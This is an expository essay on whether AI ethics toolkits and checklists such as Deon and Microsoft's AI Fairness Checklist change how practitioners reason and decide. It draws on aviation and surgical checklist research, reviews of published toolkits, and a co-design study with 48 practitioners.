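# Do Ethics Toolkits and Checklists Change How AI Practitioners Reason During Design?

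## What ethics toolkits and checklists are meant to do

An AI ethics toolkit is a packaged resource that helps people who build AI systems deal with the ethical issues their work raises. It may be a guidebook, a deck of cards, a form or a piece of software. A checklist is simply a list of items that a team completes or discusses at set points in a project. Companies, governments and universities have published many of both since the late 2010s, usually as part of responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. They are intended for practitioners, which includes engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers and anyone else whose job shapes an AI system.

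When a hiring system favours applicants from some demographic groups, the harm results from ordinary choices about data, targets and launch dates. An ethics tool helps only if it influences those choices. It is unclear whether such tools change how practitioners reason and what they decide, or only make them more aware that ethical issues exist.

### From principles to tools

Ethics toolkits and checklists grew out of statements of principle. By 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics principles and found that most had converged on a few concepts, including fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. Hardly anyone objects to these words, but that agreement can hide disagreement about what they mean. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) point out in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness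 in AI* that two teams can endorse the same principle, interpret it differently and build conflicting things, and that nobody notices the conflict while the principle stays abstract. Principles can also give a practitioner duties to several groups at once without guidance on what to do when those groups want different things.

Four kinds of resource are meant to close the gap between ethical principles and practice. Guidelines spell principles out as requirements, as the European Union's High-Level Expert Group did in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Checklists break the work into items. Deon, a checklist for data scientists from the data science company DrivenData, is organized by project stage. Documentation templates give practitioners headings for recording what they have made. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset creators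 write down a dataset's characteristics and limitations for later users. Software libraries do calculations. AI Fairness 360, which Rachel Bellamy and colleagues released in 2018, is a fairness toolkit in the narrow sense of a software library. It measures differences in a model's performance between groups of people and offers methods for reducing them.

These resources demand very different amounts of thought. A fairness library returns a number that covers only the parts of fairness someone has defined as a quantity. Practitioners told Kenneth Holstein and colleagues in 2019 that they could not express fairness as a performance gap between groups for chatbots, search engines and automated essay scoring. The UK Home Office, by contrast, says in *making ethics part of the way we design products and services* (2023) that its design ethics toolkit offers staff no right answer and encourages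 critical thinking. A practitioner can run the library correctly without reasoning about values, but using the toolkit as intended requires such reasoning, even though many people could fill in its pages without it.

### Memory, compliance and conversation

Checklists deserve a closer look, because the same sheet of paper can do three quite different jobs.

A cockpit checklist is a memory aid. Before engine start, taxi and take-off, one pilot reads out each item, and the other checks the setting and answers. Both pilots know how to set the flaps, but they might forget when they are tired or a radio call interrupts them. US regulations therefore require a procedure that spares the crew from relying on memory. This kind of checklist depends on someone already knowing the right actions and being able to write them down in advance.

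A checklist can also record compliance for people who are not in the room. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for the US space agency NASA, say that one purpose of the cockpit checklist is to let airline managers and government regulators exercise quality control over pilots. They also describe how this purpose can make the list less useful as a memory aid. After aircraft of one airline had twice landed with flight attendants still standing in the aisle, the federal inspector assigned to the airline had a step added to the list of things pilots do by hand before landing, although the aircraft already performed that step automatically. Enough such additions turn the list into what Degani and Wiener call a "dumping site", where managers put items to show that they have settled a problem, and pilots come to take the whole procedure less seriously.

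The building industry uses checklists to make people talk. The surgeon Atul Gawande described this in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), after visiting a structural engineer who worked on tall buildings. According to a retelling in Communication Currents, a publication of the US National Communication Association, the engineer kept two sets of lists. One set out the steps for electricians, plumbers and concrete workers, so that nobody forgot a dull but necessary task. The other required the experts in each field to meet regularly and discuss progress. In a passage reproduced on fs.blog, Gawande writes that this second list reflects an "entirely different philosophy about power" from the usual checklist, which dictates instructions to the workers below. The second list specifies who must look for risks together, rather than the risks themselves, many of which nobody can know beforehand.

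Madaio and colleagues argue that AI ethics is more like structural engineering than aviation, because the risks are diffuse, people disagree about what fairness means, and no known set of technical actions guarantees a good result. Yet most of the AI checklists they reviewed in 2020 consisted of yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a process for assessing its product's risks. They suspect that the format came from software engineering, where checklists standardise code reviews and security inspections, and they object that it makes a decision with many competing considerations look like a simple matter of compliance. The fairness checklist they then designed with 48 practitioners is meant to prompt discussion instead. They acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied whether structural engineering checklists work, and that the existing studies mostly use simulations. Structural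 engineering therefore offers a plausible model for an AI checklist, but little evidence that the model works.

### Values levers

A values lever is an object or procedure that opens a discussion of ethics in a team that would otherwise not have one. Katie Shilton developed the term in her dissertation, *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies*. She spent several years, around 2010, in an engineering laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose members built systems for collecting personal data through mobile phones. By her definition, a lever must open a conversation about social values and help the team agree to treat some of those values as design criteria.

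Some of the levers Shilton found had no ethical purpose. The laboratory's leaders required students to test one another's software, mainly to catch bugs. Students who had run a colleague's location tracker over a weekend saw what the data revealed about them and came back with more respect for privacy. The university's ethics review board, which existed to protect research subjects, had a less certain effect. Students treated its forms as a hurdle and left much of the writing to an administrator. One student lost all respect for the board when it approved what he considered the most invasive project possible and objected only to some forms that were not in a locked cabinet. Shilton thinks the effects differed because testing was part of the design work, while the board was outside it and did not understand the systems.

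Shilton looked for three signs that a lever had worked: the team's conversations changed, the engineers began to find social values useful in designing, and the technology itself changed. Several projects added filters, limits on how long they kept data, or a vault in which users controlled their own records. All of this evidence comes from one laboratory, where Shilton worked as the advocate for privacy and consent, and she admits that students could hardly be frank with her about her role. One postdoctoral researcher called it a relief to have her there, because the engineers no longer had to think about such problems themselves. The project may have gained better privacy protection while its engineers did less of the reasoning, which should worry anyone who appoints an ethics expert.

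Later writers have applied the idea outside that laboratory. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) applies it to a group exercise in which participants write two lists side by side on one sheet and discuss where values conflict. *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), a study of AI practitioners, describes levers as a low-effort way to start conversations about values and extends them from designers to a wider range of jobs. A checklist can also serve as a lever if its items start a conversation and the people using it have time for one.

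### What happened in surgery and aviation

The best-known success of a checklist is in medicine. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients to 0.8% among 3,955, and the in-hospital complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. However, the study had no parallel group of hospitals without the checklist, so it cannot show how much of the fall the checklist caused. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) reported no significant improvement in deaths or complications after hospitals across the province adopted surgical checklists.

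Pilots can use a checklist every day and still lose its protection. Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews of one US airline from the cockpit jump seat, over 72 flights. Some pilots called out several items at once and got the answers back together. Others left the card in its slot and recited the list from memory, or gave the correct reply without looking at the control. Pilots also skipped items that they thought other checks already covered. Degani and Wiener had set out to study the printed card, but concluded that it mattered less than how airlines conceived the list and the social conditions in which crews used it.

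*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) similarly attributes many of the difficulties of ethics work in technology companies to social and organisational factors rather than to a shortage of tools. It notes that existing tools usually do not address those factors.

### An invented example

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a hospital is about to launch a system that flags patients for extra care. In a trial, the system found 240 of the 300 patients in group A who needed extra care (80%), but only 60 of the 100 in group B (60%). The team is considering two remedies. It can lower the cut-off score for group B, which would find 20 more patients in need and raise group B's rate to 80%, but would also refer 40 people who do not need extra care. Or it can collect better data on group B, which would delay the launch by two months.

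If this team's checklist included the item "Have you tested for bias?", the team could truthfully answer yes. The answer would be the same if the two groups had come out equal, or if the team had seen the gap and done nothing about it. The tick records only that a test took place, not the 20-point difference, the 40 patients in group B whom the system missed, or what anyone intends to do about them.

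A written argument for one of the options has to contain much more. The team might write that it will launch now with the lower cut-off because a patient who misses out on care may become seriously ill, while a patient with an unneeded referral loses a morning, and it judges 20 missed patients to outweigh 40 unneeded referrals. It would also have to say that the clinic must find 60 more appointments, and that the 40 people referred unnecessarily all belong to group B, the group the change is supposed to help. Some members of group A will go without a referral at a score that would get them one in group B. The team should therefore state that it is putting an equal chance of being found ahead of identical treatment at the same score.

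A colleague could argue just as carefully for the delay. Using two cut-offs does not fix the weakness in the data, and better data might help the system find the patients it misses without sending so many others to the clinic. But during a two-month delay the system would help nobody in either group. How much that matters depends on how many patients come through in that time and how many of them the doctors would have spotted anyway, which the team cannot tell from the trial figures. Someone else might ask why the team cannot launch with the lower cut-off and collect the data afterwards. Or they might point out that the system missed 60 people in group A, more than in group B, so the case for attending to group B rests on the rate of missed cases rather than the number. None of these arguments is obviously right, but each gives colleagues reasoning they can dispute, which a ticked box does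 not.

### Four effects, and what would show them

A tool could make a difference to this hospital team at four points, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next. (Usability, meaning how easily people can use a tool, is a separate matter from its effectiveness in causing any of these changes.)

Awareness means knowing that an ethical issue exists and matters. For example, a team member might realise that the system may serve one group worse than another. A researcher could test awareness by giving practitioners an unfamiliar system, counting the relevant problems they raise without prompting, and comparing those who have used the tool with those who have not. Participants' reports that they feel more aware after a workshop are weaker evidence, because they know what the organisers hope to hear and the people who volunteer probably cared beforehand.

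Explicit reasoning about values goes further, requiring practitioners to state which values are at stake, how they conflict, who gains or loses, and why they choose one option. Recordings of meetings and drafts of design documents are better evidence of this than recollections, because they show what practitioners said and wrote while the options were still open. Ideally, someone who does not know which teams had the tool would judge whether these elements are present. The dates also matter. If the hospital team settled on the lower cut-off on Monday and wrote its reasons on Friday to complete a form, the tool may not have changed how the team decided, even if the document is excellent.

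A tool affects design decisions only if it changes something about the system or the plan, such as a cut-off, a dataset, a launch date or a feature that the team drops. Teams often revise their designs for other reasons, so to attribute a change to the tool, a researcher needs either similar teams without it or a clear trail from its use to the change. Decisions and reasoning can also change independently. The hospital team might weigh everything more carefully and still keep the single cut-off. Or an engineer might apply a software method that automatically evens out the two detection rates, and patients in group B would get different treatment without anyone having named a value.

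Outcomes are what happens to the people affected. Measuring them here would require data from after the launch on how many patients in need received extra care in each group, whether it improved their health, how unneeded referrals burdened the people called in, and whether 60 more appointments made everyone else wait longer. The surgical studies measured their checklists' effects on outcomes by counting deaths and complications. An AI team can seldom measure outcomes as cleanly. A hospital knows within weeks whether a patient has survived an operation, but it may never learn about a patient whom the system failed to flag, and a trial that shows 80% in both groups does not establish what will happen after launch.

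## Reviews of what the tools ask for and how they are tested

The simplest way to study an ethics toolkit is to read it, and several groups of researchers have done so since 2021. They looked at what work the tools involve, whom the tools are meant for and whether anyone has tested them. The reviewers did not watch teams at work, so their findings concern the tools as published. A team may get more or less out of a tool than its text suggests.

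### Who the tools are for

For *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) looked for toolkits as a practitioner seeking help might. In May and June 2021 they searched Google for phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" and added tools that earlier papers had surveyed, which gave them 57 candidates. They dropped 30, including classroom materials, purely informational pages and tools that hardly anyone seemed to use, and aimed for variety in the 27 they kept. Technology companies helped produce 16 of these. Eleven contained open-source code, and only two contained checklists. The researchers noted the language each toolkit used about values, its intended users, the work involved and any mention of the organisation where that work would happen, then grouped the passages into themes.

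Most of the toolkits were written for technical staff such as developers and data scientists. A few were meant for policymakers or advocates, and one named community groups. The tasks were mostly technical too, such as running statistical tests on a model, often inside a particular programming environment. The documentation of Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit, describes fairness as a sociotechnical problem, involving people and institutions as well as code. Wong and colleagues found that toolkits with such statements seldom helped users with the social part. For instance, a Microsoft guide called Harms Modeling tells teams to seek information from people their system might harm, but doesn't explain how to find or approach them. For one exercise it recommends a group of developers, data scientists, designers and business decision-makers, all involved in building the product.

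The toolkits also contained very little about power inside companies. Their makers mostly assume that individual reflection or team discussion will change the design. DrivenData addresses its Deon checklist to developers who "have influence over how data science gets done", but Wong and colleagues doubt that individual data scientists have much influence. In the hospital example, an engineer might be convinced that the launch should wait two months for better data, but have a manager who has promised the system for Monday. Cards from the design firm IDEO recommend that any team member be free to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature seems wrong, but a flag does not stop a launch unless someone with authority respects it. Only one of the 27, the Design Ethically toolkit, included resources for workplace organising, which might help employees enforce a pause.

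Other toolkit makers appeal to commercial interest. A guide from the company integrate.ai recommends showing business leaders "why fairness and transparency are good for business", and leaves executives to settle deadlocks. Wong and colleagues accept that this language can give a toolkit access to existing budgets and procedures, but they worry that the company's interests will then determine which ethical concerns count. They recommend that future toolkits help practitioners work with people outside technical jobs and support collective action, including through unions. Their reading of 27 toolkits supports their criticism better than their recommendations, because it cannot show that a toolkit with a chapter on organising would change more decisions.

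Larger and more recent reviews find a similar imbalance. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted 226 tools by user and by project stage. Among the 82 tools whose documentation mentioned any kind of testing, 78.0% addressed developers' work, 18.3% organisational leaders' work, and 9.8% the communities that AI systems affect. Only 17.1% of these 82 tools covered the first stage, when an organisation works out whether AI would improve on what it already does.

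*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examines the catalogue of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which held 938 tools in July 2025. Educational tools were the rarest type. The catalogue's 24 trust marks, schemes that certify AI systems as trustworthy, concentrated on testing and operation and had little on planning and design. The analysis accepts the OECD's labels, and its counts don't reflect how many people use each tool. Still, few of the tools deal with the decision about what to build, which matters to anyone who hopes that tools will change how practitioners reason during design.

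### What a tick can hide

*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) summarizes several earlier reviews and collects advice for future toolkit makers, including to support deliberation and reject box-ticking. Deon's default list, set out in DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, illustrates the trouble with box-ticking. It has 21 items, running from data collection to deployment, and a team can answer each one with yes or no.

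One item begins "Have we tested model results for fairness with respect to different affected groups" and lists unequal error rates as something to test for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank uses a model to flag fraud among 1,000 younger customers, 100 of whom are fraudsters, and 1,000 older customers, 20 of whom are fraudsters. In each group, the model catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of the honest customers. The error rates are equal, so the team can truthfully tick the item.

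Yet the model has flagged 80 fraudsters and 90 honest people among the younger customers, and 16 fraudsters and 98 honest people among the older ones. A flagged customer is innocent 53% of the time in the younger group and 86% of the time in the older group. One member of the team may think it fair to freeze every flagged account, because an honest customer has the same 10% chance of being flagged at any age. Another may object to freezing older people's accounts when about six in seven of their flags are wrong. Because fraud is more common among the younger customers, the bank cannot equalise both the error rates and the reliability of the flags unless the model is perfect. The team has to decide which kind of equality matters more, a choice that is missing from the item.

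Under another item, the team confirms that its model does not rely on variables, or stand-ins for variables, that are "unfairly discriminatory". Madaio and colleagues call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people can understand it and still disagree about what it requires. Whoever fills in the form therefore decides what counts as unfair, perhaps without knowing that others would disagree. For example, a home insurer's model might use postcodes, which track both flood risk and ethnicity. A data scientist who thinks that insurers should price risk will tick the box, but a colleague who sees the ethnic pattern as a legacy of housing discrimination will refuse to.

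Items can also conflict. In Deon's section on data collection, a team confirms that it has considered ways to limit the exposure of personal information, for example by not collecting what the analysis does not need. In the next item, it confirms that it has considered ways to test for bias later, for example by collecting data on race or gender. Both items are sensible, but the team only has to have considered these things, so it can confirm both and still not know whether to ask customers for their race.

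DrivenData can fairly defend Deon on the grounds that its items are meant to prompt discussion among people who take their ethical responsibilities seriously. It also expects teams to write down what they discuss, and it supplies real cases for each item. A team that argues for an hour over the word "unfairly" gets far more out of Deon than a reviewer would predict from the wording. A team can also get less from a better list than its wording suggests, since even airline pilots with a printed card to hand sometimes recited it from memory. A reviewer can establish from reading a checklist that a team could complete it honestly without ever facing the choice. That is a real defect, but finding out how often it matters requires watching teams.

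### How researchers have tested the tools

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined the evidence that such tools work. They considered only published evaluations, because an outsider choosing a tool has no other evidence. Between October and December 2022 they gathered 243 tools from earlier reviews and a keyword search of the ACM's digital library of computing research. They removed 98, mostly because they did not count them as tools, including 35 that were only mathematical methods and 17 high-level frameworks or principles that a practitioner could not use directly. From the remaining 145 they picked 27, aiming for a spread of types, project stages, makers and signs of adoption. Ten were software toolkits, six were formats for documenting data or models, and five were workshop guides. Industry had produced 15 of the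 27.

These 27 tools came with 37 publications. One author copied out passages about evaluation. Two authors then sorted the passages under codes, short labels for recurring ideas, and combined the codes into themes over several rounds. All three authors discussed the themes.

Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and most were small qualitative studies in laboratory settings. Nine publications reported workshops, and seven gave a worked example. Three used think-aloud interviews, in which participants say what they are thinking as they use the tool. In another three, the developers described their own experience with the tool. Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two of those studied the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Another asserted that its guide had a societal impact because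 it was effective at helping people explore ethical questions, and the last observed that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

Participants typically sat alone at a computer and tried out a software toolkit on a public dataset, often data from the 1994 US census or records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Some evaluators recruited computer science students, and others recruited only inside the large technology company where they worked. Evaluators often described these setups as "realistic" or "real world". In one study, the researchers tried to simulate a team by telling each participant to act as its decision-maker and providing a notebook of analysis supposedly done by a colleague. Participants still had no colleague who could disagree with them and no manager waiting for the product.

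Berman and colleagues accept that nobody will adopt a tool they cannot work, but argue that ease of use can conflict with a tool's purpose. Many designers wanted their tools to disrupt practitioners' existing routines as little as possible, yet nobody would need the tools if those routines were good enough. One of the 37 publications compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saved time but might leave users understanding less, because they explored less. When a tool is meant to make people reason about values, a quick and easy session may be a sign that they did little reasoning.

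This evidence calls for some caution because the search is now four years old, covered only publications in English, and could not find tests that companies keep to themselves. Michael Madaio also co-wrote *Seeing Like a Toolkit* and the 2020 checklist study, so the three works are not independent. Kuehnert and colleagues separately examined a much larger sample, and their result is hardly more encouraging. Only 82 of their 226 tools (36.3%) came with any sign of validation, even counting hypothetical case studies. Some newer tools are also still tested for usability first. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (2026), the researchers began by showing 30 designers videos of their toolkit and asking them to rate its clarity and usefulness.

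For most of these tools, there is little published evidence either way on whether they change decisions. Kuehnert and colleagues call a tool unvalidated when they find no mention of a test in its documentation, and they point out that someone else may have tested it later. Even if nobody has, the lack of a test is not evidence that the tool doesn't work.

### What a test of effectiveness would need

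Berman and colleagues distinguish a tool's effectiveness from its efficacy, which is whether it can produce the desired outcome under ideal experimental conditions. A laboratory session might establish efficacy, but to establish effectiveness, researchers need a comparison, a measured change in practice and a real setting.

Berman and colleagues use a documentation protocol for datasets to illustrate the problem. Such a protocol might be meant to stop teams from training models on data unsuited to the task. This works only if the people who compile a dataset record its relevant characteristics and the people who find it later read the record before deciding to use it. Berman and colleagues call such a chain of causes a theory of change and want evaluators to test every link if possible. Then, if the protocol made no difference, the evaluators would know whether the records were poor or nobody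 read them.

Comparing against similar teams that don't use the protocol can greatly change its estimated effect. Suppose outside reviewers judge the training data unsuitable in 30% of projects before a company introduces the protocol and in 18% a year later (these numbers are invented), a drop of 12 percentage points. If the figure also fell from 30% to 25% in those other teams, perhaps because of a scandal in the news, only 7 of the 12 points can be attributed to the protocol. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. They use it when they cannot assign teams at random, and it assumes that, without the protocol, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

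A real setting means ordinary teams with deadlines and managers, and it should include people who would not volunteer for a study of ethics. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that earlier evaluations did not control for participants' existing motivation. A tool that helps volunteers may not help people who consider ethics someone else's job.

It is hard for one study to both control who uses a tool and observe real work. Researchers can assign people to use a tool or go without it in a laboratory, but the task is artificial. If they follow teams in several companies for a year, the work is real, but it is harder to rule out other explanations for the results. Such tests are also expensive, which helps explain why Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found only two controlled experiments among 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*.

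Berman and colleagues propose borrowing from education, where researchers have faced the same problem for decades. The US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews studies of curricula and teaching programmes against published standards so that schools can see which claims rest on sound evidence. For AI tools, Berman and colleagues want evaluators to report in detail who took part, in what setting and what else might explain the result, with support from conferences, research centres and public agencies. After they wrote, the US government cancelled a contract to assist the Clearinghouse's outside evaluators in February 2025, according to Chalkbeat's *Crucial research halted as DOGE abruptly terminates Education Department contracts* (2025). A similar body for AI would need lasting funding, although the Clearinghouse still operates and had produced 271 new study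 reviews since October, according to a February 2026 notice on the blog Education Research Report.

One objection is that AI ethics has no equivalent of school test scores, because people disagree about what fairness is and so have no agreed outcome to measure. A result from one company, product or culture may not hold in another, and many of the tools are software that may change during a trial. Berman and colleagues raise these difficulties themselves and concede that nobody has yet developed measures for many goals of responsible AI.

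They reply that education is hard to evaluate too. Pupils switch classes mid-study, strikes and closures interrupt the research, and critics complain that test scores can reflect test-taking skill more than learning. Education researchers run evaluations anyway. Someone evaluating an AI tool can test one goal in one kind of workplace, without claiming that the tool makes AI fair in general. People affected by a system can help decide what would count as an improvement. Where there are too many influences to control, evaluators can record them and look for the conditions, such as a company's attitude to risk, in which a tool seems to help.

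This reply is more convincing for changes in practice than for outcomes. Two researchers who disagree about the bank's fraud model can still agree on whether the team noticed that its flags were less reliable for older customers, whether it wrote down a reason for its choice, and whether it changed the threshold. That evidence would be enough to test whether a checklist affects reasoning and decisions, and they could collect it without a shared definition of fairness. They would have to settle their disagreement before they could say whether customers were treated more fairly.

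## The co-design study of a fairness checklist

Researchers can't test whether a checklist changes decisions until they have one that teams will use. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues observed that few makers of AI checklists seemed to have involved practitioners. One exception was a list that Henriette Cramer and colleagues had made at Spotify to look for bias in its recommendations. Madaio and colleagues worried that AI teams would misuse or ignore lists written by others, as some pilots and surgeons had. They therefore used co-design, which means designing a tool with the people who will use it.

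Madaio and colleagues won a Best Paper Award for the study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Their account of work inside technology companies predates the widespread use of large language models in products, so readers need later studies to judge how much of it still holds.

### Interviews, sticky notes and storyboards

The 48 practitioners came from 12 technology companies and worked on 37 products, services or consulting engagements, in fields such as advertising, education, healthcare, finance and government. Fifteen were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The other 20 were designers, software engineers, researchers, consultants and content editors. The researchers recruited most of them by posting on AI mailing lists and social media, writing to contacts at technology companies, and asking people to pass the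 message on.

The researchers began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, asking how practitioners found and dealt with fairness problems, and what they would and wouldn't want from a checklist. They showed interviewees a surgical checklist as an example, but no fairness checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a fairness checklist from existing lists and earlier research. It had six stages, from imagining a system to maintaining it after release, with six to fourteen items in each.

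In the first round of co-design, 19 people took part in eight 90-minute workshops. The researchers laid out the checklist items in columns, one for each stage. Participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to reword, add or remove, and put coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or difficult for them, their team or their company. The notes and dots prompted discussion, including about the obstacles to using a checklist at all. After revising the list, the researchers turned participants' comments into storyboards, short sequences of drawings that showed a checklist's introduction going well or badly. In one, a product manager adapts a general checklist to the team's circumstances, shares it with colleagues and makes sure they use it.

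Twenty-one people took part in the second round, which consisted of 19 workshops. They marked up the revised list in the same way, then gave quick reactions to a series of storyboards, a method designers call speed dating. They also drew storyboards of how a checklist would ideally work for them. The researchers revised the list again and added suggested pause points, moments when work already stops and a team can go through the items.

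The second round had 21 people in 19 workshops, so at least 17 of those sessions must have had only one participant. In those 17 or more, the researchers could learn what an individual thought of an item, but not how an engineer and a manager would argue over it, and the purpose of the checklist is to start such arguments. The researchers also attribute most views to "many" or "several" participants, so readers cannot tell whether ten people or forty held a given view.

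### The six stages

The finished list, which Microsoft distributes as *AI Fairness Checklist*, opens with a page cautioning that no single definition of fairness suits every application and that no team can fully "debias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. The page also describes five kinds of fairness-related harm, meaning harm that falls unequally on groups of people. A system may deny some people opportunities, resources or information; serve them worse than others; reinforce stereotypes about them; insult them; or represent them too much or too little.

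Suppose a city's housing office wants an automated system to answer tenants' phone calls. In the **Envision** stage, before a design exists, the team considers what the system is for, who would use it or be affected by it, and whether it should exist at all. The team also consults experts, colleagues and members of the affected groups, some of whom may prefer to speak to a person. Suitable pause points include the meeting where managers approve a product and a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that the project has failed and works out why.

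The **Define** stage is meant for specification and design reviews. The team writes down how the system will work, what data it needs and what would count as fair performance. For instance, it might decide that the share of misheard words for callers with any given accent should be at most two percentage points above the share for all callers. Then it looks for harms that this measure would miss, such as cutting off callers who stammer. It also plans how to shut the system down if something unforeseen happens.

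In the **Prototype** stage, the team builds a trial version, records the limitations of its data and system, and tests the system against the criteria it set earlier. The suggested times for this work are go/no-go discussions and code reviews. Even if the system passes, the team tests it with a variety of people, because the criteria may have missed something. If what the team recorded differs from the plan, perhaps because few older tenants agreed to take part, it returns to the Define items. In the **Build** stage, the team repeats nearly all of this work with the production data and the version that will be released to the public.

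By the **Launch** stage, at the final review before release, the team needs a way to handle complaints and outside audits, and a process for deciding when to withdraw the system. The team also takes part in public benchmarks so that outsiders can compare the system with others. In the **Evolve** stage, which covers everything after launch, the team uses regular product meetings to check who is actually calling, whether the gap between accents has widened and what tenants are complaining about. It also revises the system periodically as social expectations change.

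A team that finds a harm it cannot fix has to document why and consider abandoning development or, after launch, withdrawing the system. The checklist has no final score and no step that certifies a system as fair.

### Why item 1.1 has no pass mark

The opening item, 1.1, is the clearest example of how Madaio and colleagues tried to avoid box-ticking. In 1.1.a, the team describes the system's purpose, its likely misuses, where people will use it, whom it may affect and the benefits each group can expect. The team also considers whether the system should exist and, if so, whether it should use AI. In 1.1.b, the team must "scrutinize" this description for possible harms to each group and weigh them against the benefits. In 1.1.c, it revises the plan to reduce those harms or documents why it cannot.

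The hospital system in the earlier invented example flags patients for extra care. For 1.1.a, the team would list the patients the system flags, those it doesn't, the doctors who now make referrals and the clinic staff who would see more people. One prompt in 1.1.b is about who would gain or lose power because of the system. Here, doctors would lose some control over referrals to whoever sets the cut-off score. Another prompt is about which benefits the team would give up to reduce harm, which might include an early launch.

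A numerical threshold would hardly work at this stage. The team has no model yet, so it has no error rates to compare. Harms such as an insult or doctors' loss of control over referrals have no obvious unit of measurement. Even where a team can measure something, a universal threshold would decide in advance which kind of equality matters, but the checklist's preamble says no single definition of fairness suits every system. Madaio and colleagues say they chose words such as "scrutinize" and let teams define the fairness criteria because they wanted to prompt critical conversations.

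The first draft of the checklist already used the word "scrutinize", in the item "Envision system purpose and scrutinize for potential fairness issues". The finished version is far more specific. It separates describing the system from criticising it, names the types of harm and the groups who might suffer them, and adds the step of changing the plan. These additions matter more than the verb, because a team can truthfully say it has "scrutinized" a plan after five minutes or after a whole afternoon of argument.

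Item 1.1 also weakens the written record. Under the preamble, teams are supposed to document their considerations and trade-offs, but the item requires a written reason only from a team that has found a harm and cannot remove it. A team that finds no harm has nothing to revise or explain, so the team that looks hardest may end up with the most paperwork. A company could correct this by making every team record the most serious harm it considered and why it accepted or dismissed it.

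### How teams handled fairness

The practitioners described handling fairness haphazardly. One participant's team had no process or tools for ensuring fairness. Occasionally an engineer would notice a possible fairness problem, discuss it with colleagues and find a specific fix. Others said problems came to light because people happened to sit near each other or met in the hallway.

This arrangement works only if someone notices a problem and is willing to mention it. Many participants said that the effort came mainly from committed individuals, who could become unpopular for slowing everyone down. One participant said there was no meeting where people were supposed to raise such concerns, so the only way to do it was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Some also worried about their careers. A designer recalled a panel of senior employees telling a room of junior designers to do the ethical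 thing without worrying about their careers, which the designer thought was easy advice for senior people to give.

Companies meanwhile rewarded speed. "I get paid to go fast," said a software engineer whose competitors worked to a weekly schedule. The engineer added that they went as fast as they could without doing harm. But teams without a regular way of looking for harm have trouble knowing how fast they can go without causing it.

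Much of this seems to have persisted. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) report that the 26 practitioners they interviewed often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. The last 14 interviewees described no formal technique for promoting fairness. The researchers had left fairness out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. One interviewee said he was hearing about fairness for the first time, and another thought a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%.

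### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

Some participants in the 2020 study wanted help knowing where to look. One said that "people want to do the right thing" but didn't know what it was or what questions to ask. Others had concerns but lacked permission to act on them. The designer who had sat through the panel wanted to give everyone a "big red button", an idea from software security, so that people could stop a release without their colleagues labelling them troublemakers. A checklist would make fairness work part of the official process. One product manager said that tasks outside that process were the first to be dropped under pressure, even in a room full of people who cared.

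The fairness checklist had a precedent in accessibility, the work of making products usable by disabled people. According to one manager, the accessibility checklist made the requirements so clear that a single person could ask for a review. The manager said teams had for a while released products despite accessibility problems, but now these problems "definitely block shipping". This is encouraging, but it is one person's recollection, and the checklist was only part of the change. People can also agree more easily that an image lacks a text description than that a system treats someone unfairly.

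Participants felt strongly that the checklist had to fit into their existing work, so it follows the stages of a project rather than a series of principles. Most could name points in each stage when their team already paused for review. Some companies have since tried similar arrangements. A practitioner told Boufaied and colleagues about planning templates that put fairness on the agenda when the team chose its next tasks and again when it reviewed finished work. Pause points are less helpful to startups, whose employees told Madaio and colleagues that they had no formal process for any part of software development, though they still thought a list might suggest useful questions.

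Many participants also asked for supporting material. The software engineer who got paid to go fast liked the company's privacy forms because they came with one or two completed examples, which showed what an answer should look like. The engineer was discussing an item on documenting a dataset's characteristics and limitations, a task that made several participants anxious. This is particularly hard when data arrive in a continuous stream, come from another company, or are "eyes-off", meaning that staff may not look at them.

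Nobody expected one checklist to suit every team, and participants generally thought that a product manager or another team leader should adapt it, as teams had done with privacy rules. Adapting it would let a team replace vague items with questions about its own product, but it would also let the person responsible for the release date delete the items most likely to delay the release. According to the checklist, teams will probably need to add, revise or remove items, and it has no core set of items that they must keep.

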